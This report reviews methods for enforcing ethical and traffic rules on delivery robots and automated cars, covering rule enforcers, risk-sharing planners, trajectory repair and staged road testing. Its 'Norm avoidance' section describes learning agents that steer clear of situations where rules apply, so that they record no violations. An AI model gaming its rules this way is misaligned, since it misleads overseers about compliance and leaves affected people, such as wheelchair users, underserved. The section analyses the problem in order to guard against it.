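The rules are written in a file as an Abstract State Machine, a formal notation that describes a program as a set of conditional updates. A separate server executes this file directly, so the team can test the same model that will later run on the robot and doesn't have to recode the rules by hand. The file can also specify what must never happen, such as the robot having orders to open and close a door at the same time.

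Keeping the rules in their own file also lets people change them while the robot is working. An administrator uploads a new model to the server, and the rest of the software stays the same. The invented company could use such a system to rewrite Rule 2 after a week of robots stopping for sunbathers. De Sanctis and colleagues describe this feature but report no measurements of it, so it is unclear what happens if an administrator removes a rule while a robot is fulfilling an obligation under it. The company would be wise to change rules only when the robots are in the depot, and to check each new rule as carefully as the first ones.

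To test whether the software enforces its rules correctly, De Sanctis and colleagues generated 750 cases with random conditions, worked out the right obligations for each, and compared them with the software's output. All 750 matched, which is good evidence that the software applies the rules as written. The test did not cover perception or the robot's actuators, because the test program supplied every condition and took the actuators' place. It also does not show that the rules are good. Four academics who had published on rules of this kind reviewed them, but no patients did.

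The loop took 76.1 milliseconds on average from a change in conditions to the arrival of an obligation, and 104 at worst. The test program ran on a small wheeled robot and the enforcement software on a workstation, connected by Wi-Fi. In the average time, a delivery robot at walking pace covers about 10 centimetres, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour about a metre. Executing the rules took only 1.68 milliseconds of the total, but in tests with artificial rule sets, execution time rose roughly with the square of the number of clauses and stayed under 300 milliseconds up to about 300 clauses. Speed is not a concern for the company's two rules, but if the trend continued, a traffic code of 200 rules with two clauses each would take around half a second, which is too slow for a car in traffic.

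De Sanctis and colleagues also put the system on ARI, a humanoid robot made by PAL Robotics. They used only the rule about a patient who stops exercising, and ARI showed the next exercise or asked the patient how to proceed, depending on the conditions. They demonstrated feasibility but gave no count of successes and failures. The ARI version left out time limits, although the rule language includes them. Both of the company's rules depend on time limits, so support for them would need to be built and tested before a pilot.

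### Following Rule 1 through the loop

Suppose one of the company's robots is travelling along a pavement 1.7 metres wide, and a wheelchair user is coming the other way. SLEEC@run.time would apply Rule 1 as follows.

1. The robot's camera software reports a wheelchair user 9.8 metres ahead and approaching. The monitor combines this with the stored map and sets four conditions: she is within 10 metres (true), she is heading towards the robot (true), the pavement is narrower than 2 metres (true), and the stopping place is on a kerb ramp (false).
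2. The enforcer runs the model. The main condition of Rule 1 holds and the exception about ramps does not, so the default response applies.
3. The result is an obligation to pull in to the kerb side and stop within 5 seconds, with backing up as the fallback.
4. The executor converts this into steering and stopping tasks that leave her at least 1 metre, and the robot's control software drops the delivery and performs them.
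5. Once she has passed, the main condition is false. The enforcer returns no obligation and the robot resumes its delivery.

Rule 1 gives the robot 5 seconds to pull in, which leaves no safety margin in this case. If the robot and the wheelchair user each move at 1 metre a second, they meet in about 5 seconds, so a robot that used all the time allowed would stop just as she reached it. It should therefore start pulling in immediately, and the company should treat the 5 seconds as the point at which the robot has broken the rule.

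The sharp limit of 10 metres can also make the robot pull in and set off repeatedly. If she stops 10 metres away to talk to a neighbour, small errors in the measured distance will switch the condition on and off. A margin would prevent this. For example, the rule could trigger at 10 metres and release the robot only when she is 12 metres away or has gone past.

### Scoring behaviour against people's reasons

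Some bad behaviour builds up gradually, with no obvious moment for a rule to fire. A car that follows a cyclist closely for three seconds has done little wrong, but after half a minute it is harassing her. In *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) return to the slow cyclist on the narrow road and propose a supervisor that tracks such behaviour as it builds up. They start from the idea of meaningful human control, which requires an automated system to respond to the reasons of the people it affects.

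Their supervisor gives each of three parties a score between 0 and 1. The policymaker wants the car on its own side of the road, and that score falls as the car crosses the centre line. The cyclist wants safety and comfort, so her score falls if the car comes within 8 metres and falls further if it stays there for more than 5 seconds. The driver wants to arrive, and his score falls once the car has spent more than 10 seconds within 12 metres behind her. Each score stays at 1 up to its limit and then decays exponentially:

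> score = e^(−0.2 × excess), where the excess is the number of metres or seconds past the limit

The cyclist's overall score is her safety score multiplied by her comfort score. If any party's score drops below 0.7, the supervisor triggers replanning. The planner normally treats the oncoming lane almost like an obstacle, but it can then lower the penalty for entering that lane and search again.

Suryana and colleagues ran one simulated scenario with and without the supervisor. Without the supervisor, the car stayed behind the cyclist, stopping and starting, and reached its goal in 35 seconds, by which time the driver's score had fallen to zero. With it, the driver's score fell below 0.7 after 11.5 seconds. The car then passed the cyclist and reached the goal in 18 seconds. All the scores recovered after the pass.

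The result matches the views of the interviewed experts, who were flexible about the solid lines. But the driver's impatience triggered the change, and the supervisor applies the same 0.7 threshold to his impatience as to the cyclist's safety. If a delivery company scored its customers' waiting time the same way, its robots would break rules when they were late.

With the decay that Suryana and colleagues chose, a score falls to 0.7 about 1.8 metres or seconds past its limit, so the cyclist's safety score fails whenever the car is within about 6.2 metres of her. No car can overtake on a narrow road without coming closer than that. The manoeuvre that satisfies the driver therefore breaches the cyclist's threshold throughout, and the supervisor has no way to decide which of them should prevail. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that the trigger doesn't resolve conflicts between people's reasons.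 It also doesn't assess whether it is safe to pass when there is oncoming traffic.

Although they describe the supervisor as evaluating planned actions, their implementation calculates the scores from the car's current state at each time step. The supervisor therefore detects that someone has been treated badly for a while, but doesn't compare the new path with the old one before the car takes it. They suggest using the scores to choose among candidate paths in future. This would be more useful because the supervisor could reject an overtaking path as too close before the car moved out.

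### Norm avoidance

A learning agent can respond to a norm by avoiding the situations in which the norm applies. This behavior is called norm avoidance, and it can leave the agent with no recorded violations.

Dargasz's map with the occupied bridge shows how the habit could form. An agent that had learned its delivery route without the shield kept trying to enter the blocked bridge once the shield was on, and made no deliveries in 1,000 episodes. Neufeld and colleagues had already encountered the same problem with their supervisor. Dargasz solved it by training the delivery network with the shield already in place, after which the agent took the free bridge and delivered every time. The detour was desirable in this case, but the agent took it because the shield had made the other route useless for deliveries, not out of consideration for the person on the bridge.

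Suppose the invented company lets its robots learn their routes. One street takes 10 time steps and is popular with wheelchair users, while a parallel street takes 12. Learning agents usually discount a reward for each step of delay. With Dargasz's factor of 0.9, a delivery reward of 1 is worth 0.35 by the first street and 0.28 by the second. If giving way under Rule 1 adds three steps on average, the first street's value falls to 0.25, and the robot learns to use the second. It then avoids wheelchair users without having been told to and without breaking any rule.

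Wheelchair users on the first street might be glad to see fewer robots, but residents, including some wheelchair users, may wait longer for their deliveries or lose the service. The robots also have too few encounters with wheelchair users for the pilot to show whether Rule 1 works. De Sanctis and colleagues' definitions would not reveal the problem. They classify a robot as "ethics-respectful" when none of its rules is triggered, on the assumption that the rules are complete, so a robot that avoids every wheelchair user would qualify.

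Dargasz's split design removes part of the incentive to avoid situations that trigger enforcement. The delivery network trains separately from the rescue network, so rescues never count as delays in its training and it can't learn to avoid them. Prohibitions still create the incentive because the delivery network has to train with the shield on. Banning learning inside the robot wouldn't be enough either, because ordinary route-planning software that records how long each street takes would also start to avoid streets where enforcement causes delays. The simplest precaution for a pilot is to fix the routes in advance. If that is impractical, the company can compare the streets its robots use before and after it turns enforcement on.

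### Guarantees and what they assume about perception

The designs offer different guarantees. Dargasz proves that when the rescue policy takes over, its next move also complies with every other obligation the agent has accepted by then. The proof assumes that the labels are true and that the networks correctly identify which moves comply, and a network's error led to the 438 pushes. SLEEC@run.time guarantees the response that the rules prescribe for the conditions it receives, provided the robot carries it out. Reasons-based supervision guarantees only that the planner will try again.

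An enforcement layer like SLEEC@run.time best fits the company's trial, because the rules are already in the form it uses and a pavement robot with a conventional planner has no learned policy to shield. A shield would be more useful to a company whose planner is a learned policy, but that company should write the shield's safety limits, such as a minimum distance from any person, by hand where it can.

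None of the three designs has been shown to cope with faulty perception, since Dargasz's grid and Suryana and colleagues' simulator also supplied the facts directly. On a real pavement, the camera software might mistake a wheelchair user for a seated pedestrian, or miss her behind a parked van. The shield would then permit a move towards her, the enforcer would return no obligation, and her score would stay at 1.

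The company can reduce such misses by applying Rule 1 whenever the software rates a wheelchair user as reasonably likely. The robots will then sometimes pull in for a pushchair or a shopping trolley, which adds a few seconds to the delivery. To find the remaining misses, someone has to watch the street or the video and compare it with the enforcement layer's log, because the log will have no wheelchair user recorded in those cases.

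## Enforcing a fair distribution of risk

Software that enforces a rule must first decide whether the rule applies, for example whether the person ahead is a wheelchair user. A planner can also act without settling such questions, by estimating risk. For each possible path, it estimates the probability of hitting each person and the severity of the injury, then multiplies the two to get that person's risk. It then compares how the paths distribute risk among people. This kind of enforcement is part of how the planner scores paths.

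A team at the Technical University of Munich built such a planner for cars. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) sets out the method and appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* the following year. Geisslinger's doctoral thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), changes one of the formulas and reports fuller results.

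### From candidate paths to individual risks

The planner repeats four steps ten times a second:

1. It generates candidate paths for the next 2 seconds by varying the car's sideways position and speed, and works out every road user's risk on each one.
2. It sorts the paths into four levels: physically impossible, leading to a collision, above a set limit on risk, and valid.
3. It takes the best level that contains any paths and calculates a cost for each path in it.
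4. It starts driving the cheapest path, then plans again.

To get the probability of a collision, a neural network predicts where each road user will be, as a most likely position with a bell-shaped spread around it. The probability is the share of that spread that overlaps the car. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and stands for the chance that the collision causes a serious injury. The team fitted a curve for it to American crash records:

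> H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁ × Δv − c_area))

Here Δv is the person's sudden change in velocity, which depends on both parties' speeds and masses and on the angle of impact. The constants come from the crash records and differ between people inside vehicles and pedestrians or cyclists. A cyclist is lighter than a car and has no bodywork around her, so her score is much higher than the driver's in the same collision. The formula does not include age or sex, in line with the German and European guidance.

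A person's risk on a path is the highest value of probability times harm at any moment along it.

### The formulas for sharing risk

A path's cost normally combines risk with comfort and progress towards the destination. The risk part has four terms. For n individual risks R₁ to Rₙ, they are:

- Total risk: (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n
- Equality: the sum of the differences |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all pairs, divided by the number of pairs
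- Priority for the worst-off: (the largest H on the path)^γ, with γ at least 1
- Responsibility: r₁R₁ + r₂R₂ + … + rₙRₙ, with each r at least 0 and less than 1

The planner adds them up with weights:

> risk cost = w_B × total risk + w_E × equality + w_M × worst-off − (w_B / n) × responsibility

The worst-off term measures the worst injury anyone could suffer on the path, however unlikely, so it uses harm rather than risk. The exponent γ shrinks the result to roughly the size of the other terms.

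The responsibility term makes a person's risk count for less if she helped create the danger. A pedestrian who crosses on a red light gets a higher r, and every motor vehicle gets a small one for its mass and speed. Geisslinger and colleagues hope this will discourage people from stepping out in front of cars they know will stop. They concede that the term can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one fleeing danger.

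Geisslinger changed this formula from the 2022 version, which did not divide the responsibility term by n. With two people and an r of 0.6, that version would have subtracted more for the pedestrian's risk than the total-risk term added, so the planner could have lowered its cost by endangering her. With the division, her risk always adds to the cost.

### Two paths past a cyclist

Suppose a car can pass close to a cyclist (path A) or swing out towards the oncoming lane (path B). The figures are invented.

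| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist's risk | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Passenger's risk | 0.0010 | 0.0035 |
| Sum of the two risks | 0.0050 | 0.0055 |
| Difference between them | 0.0030 | 0.0015 |
| Highest individual risk | 0.0040 | 0.0035 |

A has the lower total risk, but B spreads risk more equally and has a lower maximum risk. If the planner used only the total-risk and equality terms, it would choose B unless total risk had more than six times the weight of equality.

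The worst-off term can't be calculated from the table alone, because it uses harm and the table gives risks. Suppose the cyclist's 0.0040 on path A is a 1% chance of harm 0.4, and the passenger's 0.0035 on path B is a 0.5% chance of harm 0.7 from an oncoming lorry. If nobody faces a worse injury on either path, the term favours A, even though the highest individual risk is lower on B. With an illustrative γ of 6, 0.4 becomes about 0.004 and 0.7 becomes about 0.118, so the unlikely lorry crash determines which path is chosen unless the worst-off term has a tiny weight.

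The equality term has a different fault, which is that it can reward making someone less safe. If the passenger's risk on path A rose from 0.0010 to 0.0020 and the cyclist's stayed the same, the total-risk term would go up by 0.0005, but the equality term would go down by 0.0010. With equal weights, the planner would score this change as an improvement. For two people, this happens whenever equality has more than half the weight of total risk. Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights in their simulations.

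### Who gained and who lost in simulation

The ethical planner was compared in 2,000 simulated scenarios with a selfish planner, which minimised only its own car's risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical planner's own car faced about the same risk as the selfish planner's, while other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, faced less.

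Geisslinger repeated the comparison with weights from a survey (0.53 for total risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for the worst-off) and added up the harm from all the simulated collisions. He also ran each term alone. The column for other road users includes pedestrians and cyclists.

| Planner | Own car | Other road users | Pedestrians and cyclists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
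| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Ethical (three terms) | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

The ethical planner more than halved the harm to pedestrians and cyclists compared with the selfish one. Geisslinger describes this as a shift of harm onto the automated car, whose figure rose by 0.51. But harm to people in other vehicles rose by 1.07, from 3.16 under the selfish planner to 4.23 under the ethical one, when calculated by subtracting the figure for pedestrians and cyclists from that for other road users.

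The table also gives little reason to prefer the full formula to total risk alone, which did slightly better for everyone except pedestrians and cyclists and only 0.08 worse for them. The worst-off term alone caused nearly as much harm as ignoring risk altogether, and it was worse for pedestrians and cyclists than the selfish planner. Since one person's injury in one collision can add as much as 1 to these totals, a single crash could account for the smaller differences.

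The scenarios were harder than ordinary driving because some were built to be critical. In a 2023 competition that used scenarios from the same collection, the winning planners solved only 36% of the scenarios in one phase and 50% in the other. The other road users followed fixed tracks and never reacted, so a vehicle behind could drive into a car that slowed down. For the same reason, the team left the responsibility term out of the tests.

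### A ceiling on risk

The limit in step 2, which the team calls the maximum acceptable risk, works much like a shield, since it removes paths before the planner compares the rest. Unlike a shield, the limit no longer applies when no path meets it. The planner then ignores comfort and progress and minimises the risk cost until it finds a valid path.

Geisslinger illustrates the risk limit with a car behind a slow scooter on a country road, with lorries coming the other way. Without a limit, the planner overtakes because the penalty for lost speed grows the longer the car stays behind the scooter. With a limit of one in ten million, the car stays behind, even without a rule about overtaking. This works only if the planner looks far enough ahead, and 1 second was too short to assess the danger of overtaking.

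The risk limit reduced harm more than switching from selfish to ethical planning did. The switch reduced total harm by only 0.33, to 15.21, and adding a limit of 0.00001 to the ethical planner reduced it to 12.00. With a limit ten times stricter, total harm was higher, at 12.73. Geisslinger attributes this increase to the simulation, in which slowing down can cause a crash because the vehicles behind don't brake.

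A number like this is also easier to debate in public than a set of weights. Geisslinger and colleagues want society to decide how much risk it will accept in return for mobility. They suggest the safety of human drivers as a first indication, but they note that people will probably expect automated cars to be much safer.

### Principles that pull in different directions

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) replied to the planner in the same journal, in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. As Tolksdorf and colleagues summarise the objection, the planner takes some ethical principles out of context, and the principles directly oppose each other in certain scenarios.

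The worst-off term is plausibly a principle used out of context. It goes back to the philosopher John Rawls, who asked how to arrange the basic institutions of a society that people live under all their lives, whereas the planner applies it to a possible collision in the next 2 seconds. A cyclist who is worst off on this street may be wealthy and in excellent health. The term also doesn't pick out the person at greatest risk.

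In his thesis, Geisslinger treats the conflict between these principles as the reason to combine them, since each leads to absurd choices on its own. A vehicle that followed only the equality principle would choose certain and maximal harm to two people over a 10% chance of slight harm to one of them. If it followed only the worst-off principle, it would choose certain harms of 0.6 and 0.5 over a 50% chance of harm 1.0 to each person, although the second option has the lower total risk. If it considered only total risk, it could let one person carry all the danger.

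That is a good argument against relying on any one principle, but it doesn't show that a weighted sum is the right way to combine them. In a weighted sum, the choice of weights decides most of the ethical questions.

### Where the weights come from

Geisslinger got his weights from an online survey with nine questions. In each, participants chose the better of two options affecting the same two people. In one example, the first option gives the first person an 80% chance of harm 0.6 and leaves the second safe, while the other option gives the first person a 70% chance of harm 0.4 and the second a 20% chance of harm 1.0. He found the weights that best reproduced each participant's answers, then averaged them across participants.

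Geisslinger recruited participants through LinkedIn and the journal article, and 247 remained after he removed those who had clicked through too fast. About 80% were men, most were German, and the largest age group was 20 to 30. The model fit their answers fairly well. For 80.6% of participants, some set of weights reproduced all nine answers, compared with about 7% for random answers. But the weights varied widely between participants, spanning about 85 percentage points for the worst-off principle. Geisslinger acknowledges that the average is a compromise and not a consensus, and suggests asking people in future which settings they could accept.

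Even with a better sample, two problems would remain. The questions used probabilities like 20% and 80%, whereas the average risk to the car in the simulations was about 0.00003, and people may well weigh remote dangers differently. The survey also covered only how to share risk, not how much risk to accept for the sake of speed. The team set the weight of risk against speed by experiment when it built the basic planner, without consulting the public, although this weight affects every cyclist the car overtakes.

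### How far to trust the estimates

The two-path example shows how accurate the harm figures have to be. Path A has the lower total risk, but if the true harm to the cyclist is more than 25% above the estimate, path B does. An error of that size seems quite possible, because the car has no information about how many people are in another vehicle, where they sit or what safety equipment they have, and the curve describes averages from American crashes.

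The probabilities include uncertainty about where people will move, but not about whether the sensors have detected them or placed them correctly. A cyclist whom the cameras miss therefore adds nothing to the calculated risk of any path, just as she would not trigger a rule. The predictions also assign some probability to places where a vehicle cannot go, which Geisslinger says makes the planner underestimate collisions.

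The invented delivery company has a more basic difficulty. A robot that blocks a kerb ramp can strand a wheelchair user in the road, where the danger to her comes from cars and there is almost no chance of the robot hitting her. The Munich planner excludes risks between other road users on the ground that its choice of path doesn't affect them, but in this case it does. The harm curve is also inaccurate near zero impact speed, which hardly matters for cars but matters a good deal for a robot at walking pace. The company could use risk estimates to choose a passing distance, but it would still need Rule 1.

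### Risk from every road user's point of view

The Munich planner estimates every risk using only its own car's information. Tolksdorf and colleagues argue that this isn't enough, because two road users can face different risks from the same encounter. A collision may injure one more than the other, and one may be less sure of what the other is about to do. For example, when a car overtakes in another driver's blind spot, that driver is in full view of the car but doesn't know it is there.

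They say that the Munich planner accounts for neither difference. They seem to be wrong about injuries, since its harm formula scores the cyclist and the driver separately, but they are right about uncertainty. Their own planner accounts for uncertainty by estimating how well each other road user can predict the automated car's movements, then calculating the risk from that person's perspective. It can minimise the car's own risk (egoistic), everyone else's (altruistic) or the average of the two (collective).

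The setting changed how the car drove. At one T-junction, the egoistic planner turned left ahead of an approaching car, while the collective planner let that car pass first. At a merge, the collective planner accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its movements well, and dropped back to a wider gap when they couldn't.

The collective planner produced the modest shift of risk onto the automated car described earlier, and its overall risk was equal to or lower than the egoistic planner's. The altruistic planner did worst, exposing its own car to a great deal of risk without consistently making others much safer than the collective planner did. Considering others did not always slow the car down. At merges, the collective planner covered slightly more distance than the egoistic one when others could predict its movements well, but it covered slightly less at T-junctions,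 which made up 547 of the 683 scenarios.

The weak point is that a real car would have to infer what other people expect of it, perhaps from where they are looking. A car that wrongly infers that a cyclist has seen it will drive more assertively around someone who is unprepared.

### Whether a regulator can check a weighted sum

A regulator can read the weights, and the Munich team has published its code. But an inspector can't tell from an equality weight of 0.12 how much room a cyclist will get. Watching the car may not help much either, because Geisslinger found that the selfish and ethical planners took almost the same path in any one scenario and that the difference emerged only over many scenarios.

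As remedies, he proposes either requiring manufacturers to disclose how their software meets ethical requirements, which would reveal some trade secrets, or having regulators test cars in scenarios where the principles conflict. Some of his own scenarios already produce such conflicts, with the preferred paths under two principles ending on average more than 10 metres apart after 2 seconds. But nobody has yet settled what would count as a pass.

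The ceiling on risk is easier to audit. An inspector can search a car's log for moments when it took a path above the limit even though one below it was available. A similar search can confirm that the car always chose the path its formula ranked best. Both checks rely on the car's own estimates of probability and harm, so they would pass a car that followed its formula but underestimated every danger to cyclists. To catch that, the regulator would have to measure something outside the formula, such as how closely and how fast the car actually passes people.

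### From announcement to road test

The Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2023) announced in February 2023 that the team would test the software in street traffic on its research vehicle, EDGAR. Geisslinger's thesis, accepted in April 2024, includes no vehicle tests and lists the work on EDGAR as a future step. All the planner results given here come from simulation.

The prototype was also too slow to use on the road. Predicting the movements of five road users and working out where they could legally go took about 107 milliseconds on a single core of a laptop processor, more than the 100 available in each planning cycle. Each candidate path then added about 2.7 milliseconds, including 1.6 for the risk and responsibility calculations. Geisslinger expects a faster programming language and parallel processing to make it fast enough.

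## Moving from simulation to a real vehicle

Mechanisms like the Munich risk planner start in simulation because, as *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) points out, exhaustive real-world testing is costly, impractical and dangerous. A team that goes further moves through stages, each with less control over the test conditions.

### The stages and when to stop

Karle, Betz and colleagues (2023), in *EDGAR*, describe the usual order for testing research vehicles. Engineers test individual modules, then the complete software in simulation, then the software on the vehicle's own hardware, and finally the vehicle itself. An ethics pilot needs smaller steps once testing moves to a real vehicle. The stopping rules below are suggestions for the invented delivery company, not an industry standard.

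In simulation, the company tests whether the enforcement layer produces the right behaviour when its information is correct. Simulated failures do little harm, so the standard can be strict. If a simulated robot breaks Rule 1 or Rule 2 even though it had the facts and could have complied, the company fixes the fault before going on.

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the robot's own computer runs the complete software while a simulator supplies the sensor data and receives the steering and braking commands. The test shows whether the software responds fast enough on that computer. A single late response under full load, such as an alert that reaches the operator after 6 seconds when Rule 2 allows 5, is reason enough to stop.

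On a closed track, the company stages encounters in which the robot uses its own sensors, wheels and brakes. Recruited wheelchair users approach it on a marked-out pavement 1.7 metres wide while an employee holds a stop button. The company should stop testing if the robot touches anyone or the employee has to prevent it from doing so. It should also stop testing if the robot behaves differently from the simulated one and nobody can explain why, because that casts doubt on all the earlier results.

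The next stage is to run the layer in shadow mode on real deliveries, with an attendant beside each robot. This shows how well the robots recognise people on real streets and how many alerts they would raise. The layer isn't ready to take control if reviewers watching the video find wheelchair users it missed, or if it would have sent operators more alerts than they can answer.

Supervised public operation keeps the attendant (or, in a car, a safety driver) but gives the enforcement layer control. The company can now see how passers-by respond when a robot pulls in or backs away. It should return to an earlier stage if anyone is injured, if attendants repeatedly have to correct the robots, or if wheelchair users report that the manoeuvre gets in their way. Attendants can hide failures by lifting a robot off a ramp or calling an ambulance themselves, so the company has to record each such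 act as something the robot didn't do.

Once the attendant leaves, the robot and the remote operator must do everything the attendant did. If alerts go unanswered for too long, or a robot leaves somebody stuck in the road before an operator reacts, the attendants should come back. Any later change to the rules or the software should go through simulation again before it is used on the street.

### Repairing a path that breaks a traffic rule

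The Technical University of Munich has put an enforcement layer on EDGAR, the research vehicle on which it also planned to test the risk planner. EDGAR is a Volkswagen van with added cameras, laser scanners and radar. The layer enforces traffic law, not ethical rules, but an ethical layer might work the same way. *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Xing and colleagues, 2024) describes how the layer keeps the lawful part of a planned path and replaces the rest.

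Their main example is the rule for stop signs, under which a car may cross the stop line only after standing still behind it for 3 seconds. In one recorded scenario, the planned path rolled over the line without stopping. The repair took five steps:

1. A monitor found the moment at which the path would first break the rule, 3.0 seconds ahead.
2. A logic solver looked for a condition that would satisfy the rule if it became true, starting with those it expected to be easiest to change. Its first choice concerned the past, which no manoeuvre can alter. Its next choice was to keep the line in front of the car for the whole of the plan.
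3. The layer calculated the latest moment at which the car could still comply by braking, 2.4 seconds ahead. The car would follow its original path until then.
4. From that point, the layer worked out which positions and speeds the car could reach without breaking the rule or hitting anything, and found a smooth path through them.
5. It checked the new path against the rule before sending it to the controls.

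If the layer finds no repair, the car needs a fallback, such as a fail-safe path.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on 150 scenarios recorded on German roads. It repaired 98.9% of the stop-line violations and 75.0% of the cases in which a car failed to give way at a junction. Two methods that replanned the whole path repaired 67.0% and 69.7% of the stop-line violations and about a third of the junction cases. Some failures were unavoidable because the car could no longer comply by the time the recording began.

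The next tests ran in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The nominal planner accounted for speed limits and traffic lights but few other rules. With the repair layer, the simulated car waited 3 seconds at a stop line and, in another test, gave way to an oncoming vehicle before turning left.

On the EDGAR van, the nominal planner took no account of formal traffic rules. The repair layer stopped the van just before a marked line, where it waited for about 5 seconds instead of 3 because heavy sensor processing slowed the rest of the software. Lin and colleagues report that the van otherwise drove much like the simulated car, and conclude that they can rely on CARLA for further development.

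The test gives only limited support for that conclusion. It covered only the stop-line rule, and Lin and colleagues don't report how many runs they made. They tried the left-turn rule, which requires the car to judge what another driver will do, only in simulation. The method also works from a map of lanes and stop lines, so the van probably didn't have to recognise the line with its cameras. The simulator had not predicted the extra 2 seconds. They did no harm at a stop line, but a similar slowdown would use up much of the 5 seconds that Rule 1 allows a robot to pull in.

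Designers of an ethical layer should also be wary of copying the timing of safety systems. Lin and colleagues say designers of safety systems prefer to intervene as late as possible, which leaves the nominal planner the most freedom. But an early, visible reaction is better for a person waiting to see whether a vehicle will give way. If the robot brakes at the last possible moment, the wheelchair user has already had to decide whether to trust it.

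### Lab2Car and the planner that stayed on the track

Researchers at Motional, nuTonomy's successor, wanted to try experimental planners on real cars, but such planners often produce paths that are unsafe, uncomfortable or physically impossible to drive. *Lab2Car* (Heim, Suárez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2024) describes a wrapper that treats the planner's path as a rough sketch and converts it into limits on how far the car may go to either side and how far forward it may be at each moment. An optimiser then finds a comfortable path within those limits.

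The wrapper has several settings. "Map" accounts only for fixed obstacles. "Stay-behind" also makes the car yield to anyone it expects to cross its path, and "Stay-ahead" lets the car go first if the planner's sketch shows it going first.

Heim and colleagues first replayed 30-second scenarios from Motional's Las Vegas driving logs in a simulator. Of these, 1,602 showed ordinary lane-following and 413 came from the pick-up and drop-off areas of casinos. One of the planners, Urban Driver, had learned to imitate human drivers. Its front collisions fell from an average of 0.063 per scenario under Map to 0.010 under Stay-behind, but its average distance travelled also fell, from 214 metres to 112.

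They then tested Urban Driver on a private track in 17 kinds of encounter, 8 in which the car followed another vehicle and 9 in which a vehicle cut in. Under Map, the safety driver had to take over twice because the car failed to stop for the vehicle ahead. The team replayed those moments in simulation and found that the car would have crashed, and that Stay-behind would have prevented it. Under Stay-behind and Stay-ahead, the safety driver never had to take over on the track. But the ride was uncomfortable, and Urban Driver repeatedly got stuck after stopping, so Heim and colleagues kept it off public roads.

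A second planner, a classical search method called A*, got further. It completed 17 of 18 staged scenarios on the track and got stuck in a narrow gap in the other. It then drove in casino pick-up areas in Las Vegas with a safety driver, who never had to take over to prevent a collision. However, A* drove only 641.3 metres in total, over nearly two hours, which is far too little to show how often a takeover would be needed.

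The Lab2Car wrapper contains no ethical rules, but Motional's use of it is still relevant. Urban Driver did not advance to the next stage of testing because it got stuck, even though the wrapper had dealt with the collisions. A delivery robot that gives way and then never moves again would be just as unready, especially if it has stopped on a kerb ramp.

The replays would also make shadow mode more informative. In shadow mode, the log becomes less useful after the first moment the enforcement would have acted, because the robot drives on and later events differ from what would have followed an intervention. Replaying that moment with the enforcement in control shows what the robot would have done over the next few seconds, but not how the people nearby would have responded.

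An ethics team could also put its experimental layer in front of a wrapper like this, so that a badly written rule can't make the robot hit someone, but the wrapper may then hide the rule's faults. Heim and colleagues suggest looking for such faults by comparing the planner's sketch with the final path, and the same comparison would work for an ethical layer.

### Rare events and slow reactions

A detector that performs very well in tests can raise mostly false alarms on the street if what it detects is rare. Suppose one in every 1,000 people a robot passes needs help, and its detector recognises 95% of those people and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. For every 1,000 people, it will raise about 10 false alarms and one real one, so about one alarm in 11 will be real.

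Simulated tests can make the detector's alarms seem more reliable than they would be in real use. If half the people in the test scenarios need help, 99% of its alarms will be correct. In the company's town, the share of people who need help is probably well below 1 in 1,000, and at 1 in 10,000 only about 1 in 100 alarms would be correct.

If each of the company's 300 daily deliveries takes a robot past 20 people, the robots pass 6,000 people a day and raise about 60 false alarms. Under Rule 2, each false alarm stops a robot until an operator releases it. Operators who find nothing wrong 60 times a day will probably start releasing robots without looking properly, and may release one that has found someone ill.

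Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would make about half the alarms real at the original rate of one real case in 1,000. The robot could also look for a few seconds before raising the alarm. This helps with errors that come and go, but not with persistent ones, such as mistaking a heap of coats for a person.

The detector may also work better for some people than for others. *Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which perception software for automated driving failed to detect children at a rate 20.14% higher than adults. A company that measures only the average detection rate would not notice such a difference.

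Delay is the other common problem. In 100 milliseconds, a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres, and a delivery robot at 5 mph (8 km/h) travels about 0.2 metres, a fifth of the 1 metre of space it must leave a wheelchair user under Rule 1.

The sensors, the planner, the enforcement layer and the brakes also each add delay. Lin and colleagues' repair method took 114 milliseconds on average on a server with 2 terabytes of memory, and a vehicle at 50 km/h travels about 1.6 metres in that time. A planner can allow for a constant delay by planning from where the vehicle will be when the command takes effect. A delay that varies with the computer's load is harder to allow for, so hardware-in-the-loop tests should use the busiest street the company can simulate and record the slowest response as well as the average.

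### Searching for moral tension in simulation

Simulation is more useful when the team deliberately searches for difficult cases. *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reviews the main methods. Many use a fitness function to score how close each simulated run came to breaking a requirement, then focus the search on the most promising scenarios. The program LawBreaker, for example, varies scenarios to find ones in which a car violates traffic law.

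A team searching for ethical problems in this way needs something to score. *Ethics Assurance in Swarm Engineering*, a preprint posted in September 2026, proposes looking for "moral tension", where uncertainty and moral values together create a conflict between objectives, so that improving one makes another worse. Its example is a group of drones that drive birds away from airport runways. A drone has to get close enough to make the birds move, but if it gets too close, it frightens them and they may get hurt.

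The proposed method, "moral vectoring", places each option in a space with measurable coordinates, such as distance from the birds and their level of stress, and looks for directions that reduce harm. It penalizes each direction of flight for effects such as injuries and breaking up the drones' formation. The preprint warns against averaging the penalties with fixed weights, because the first injury would then count no more than the thousand-and-first.

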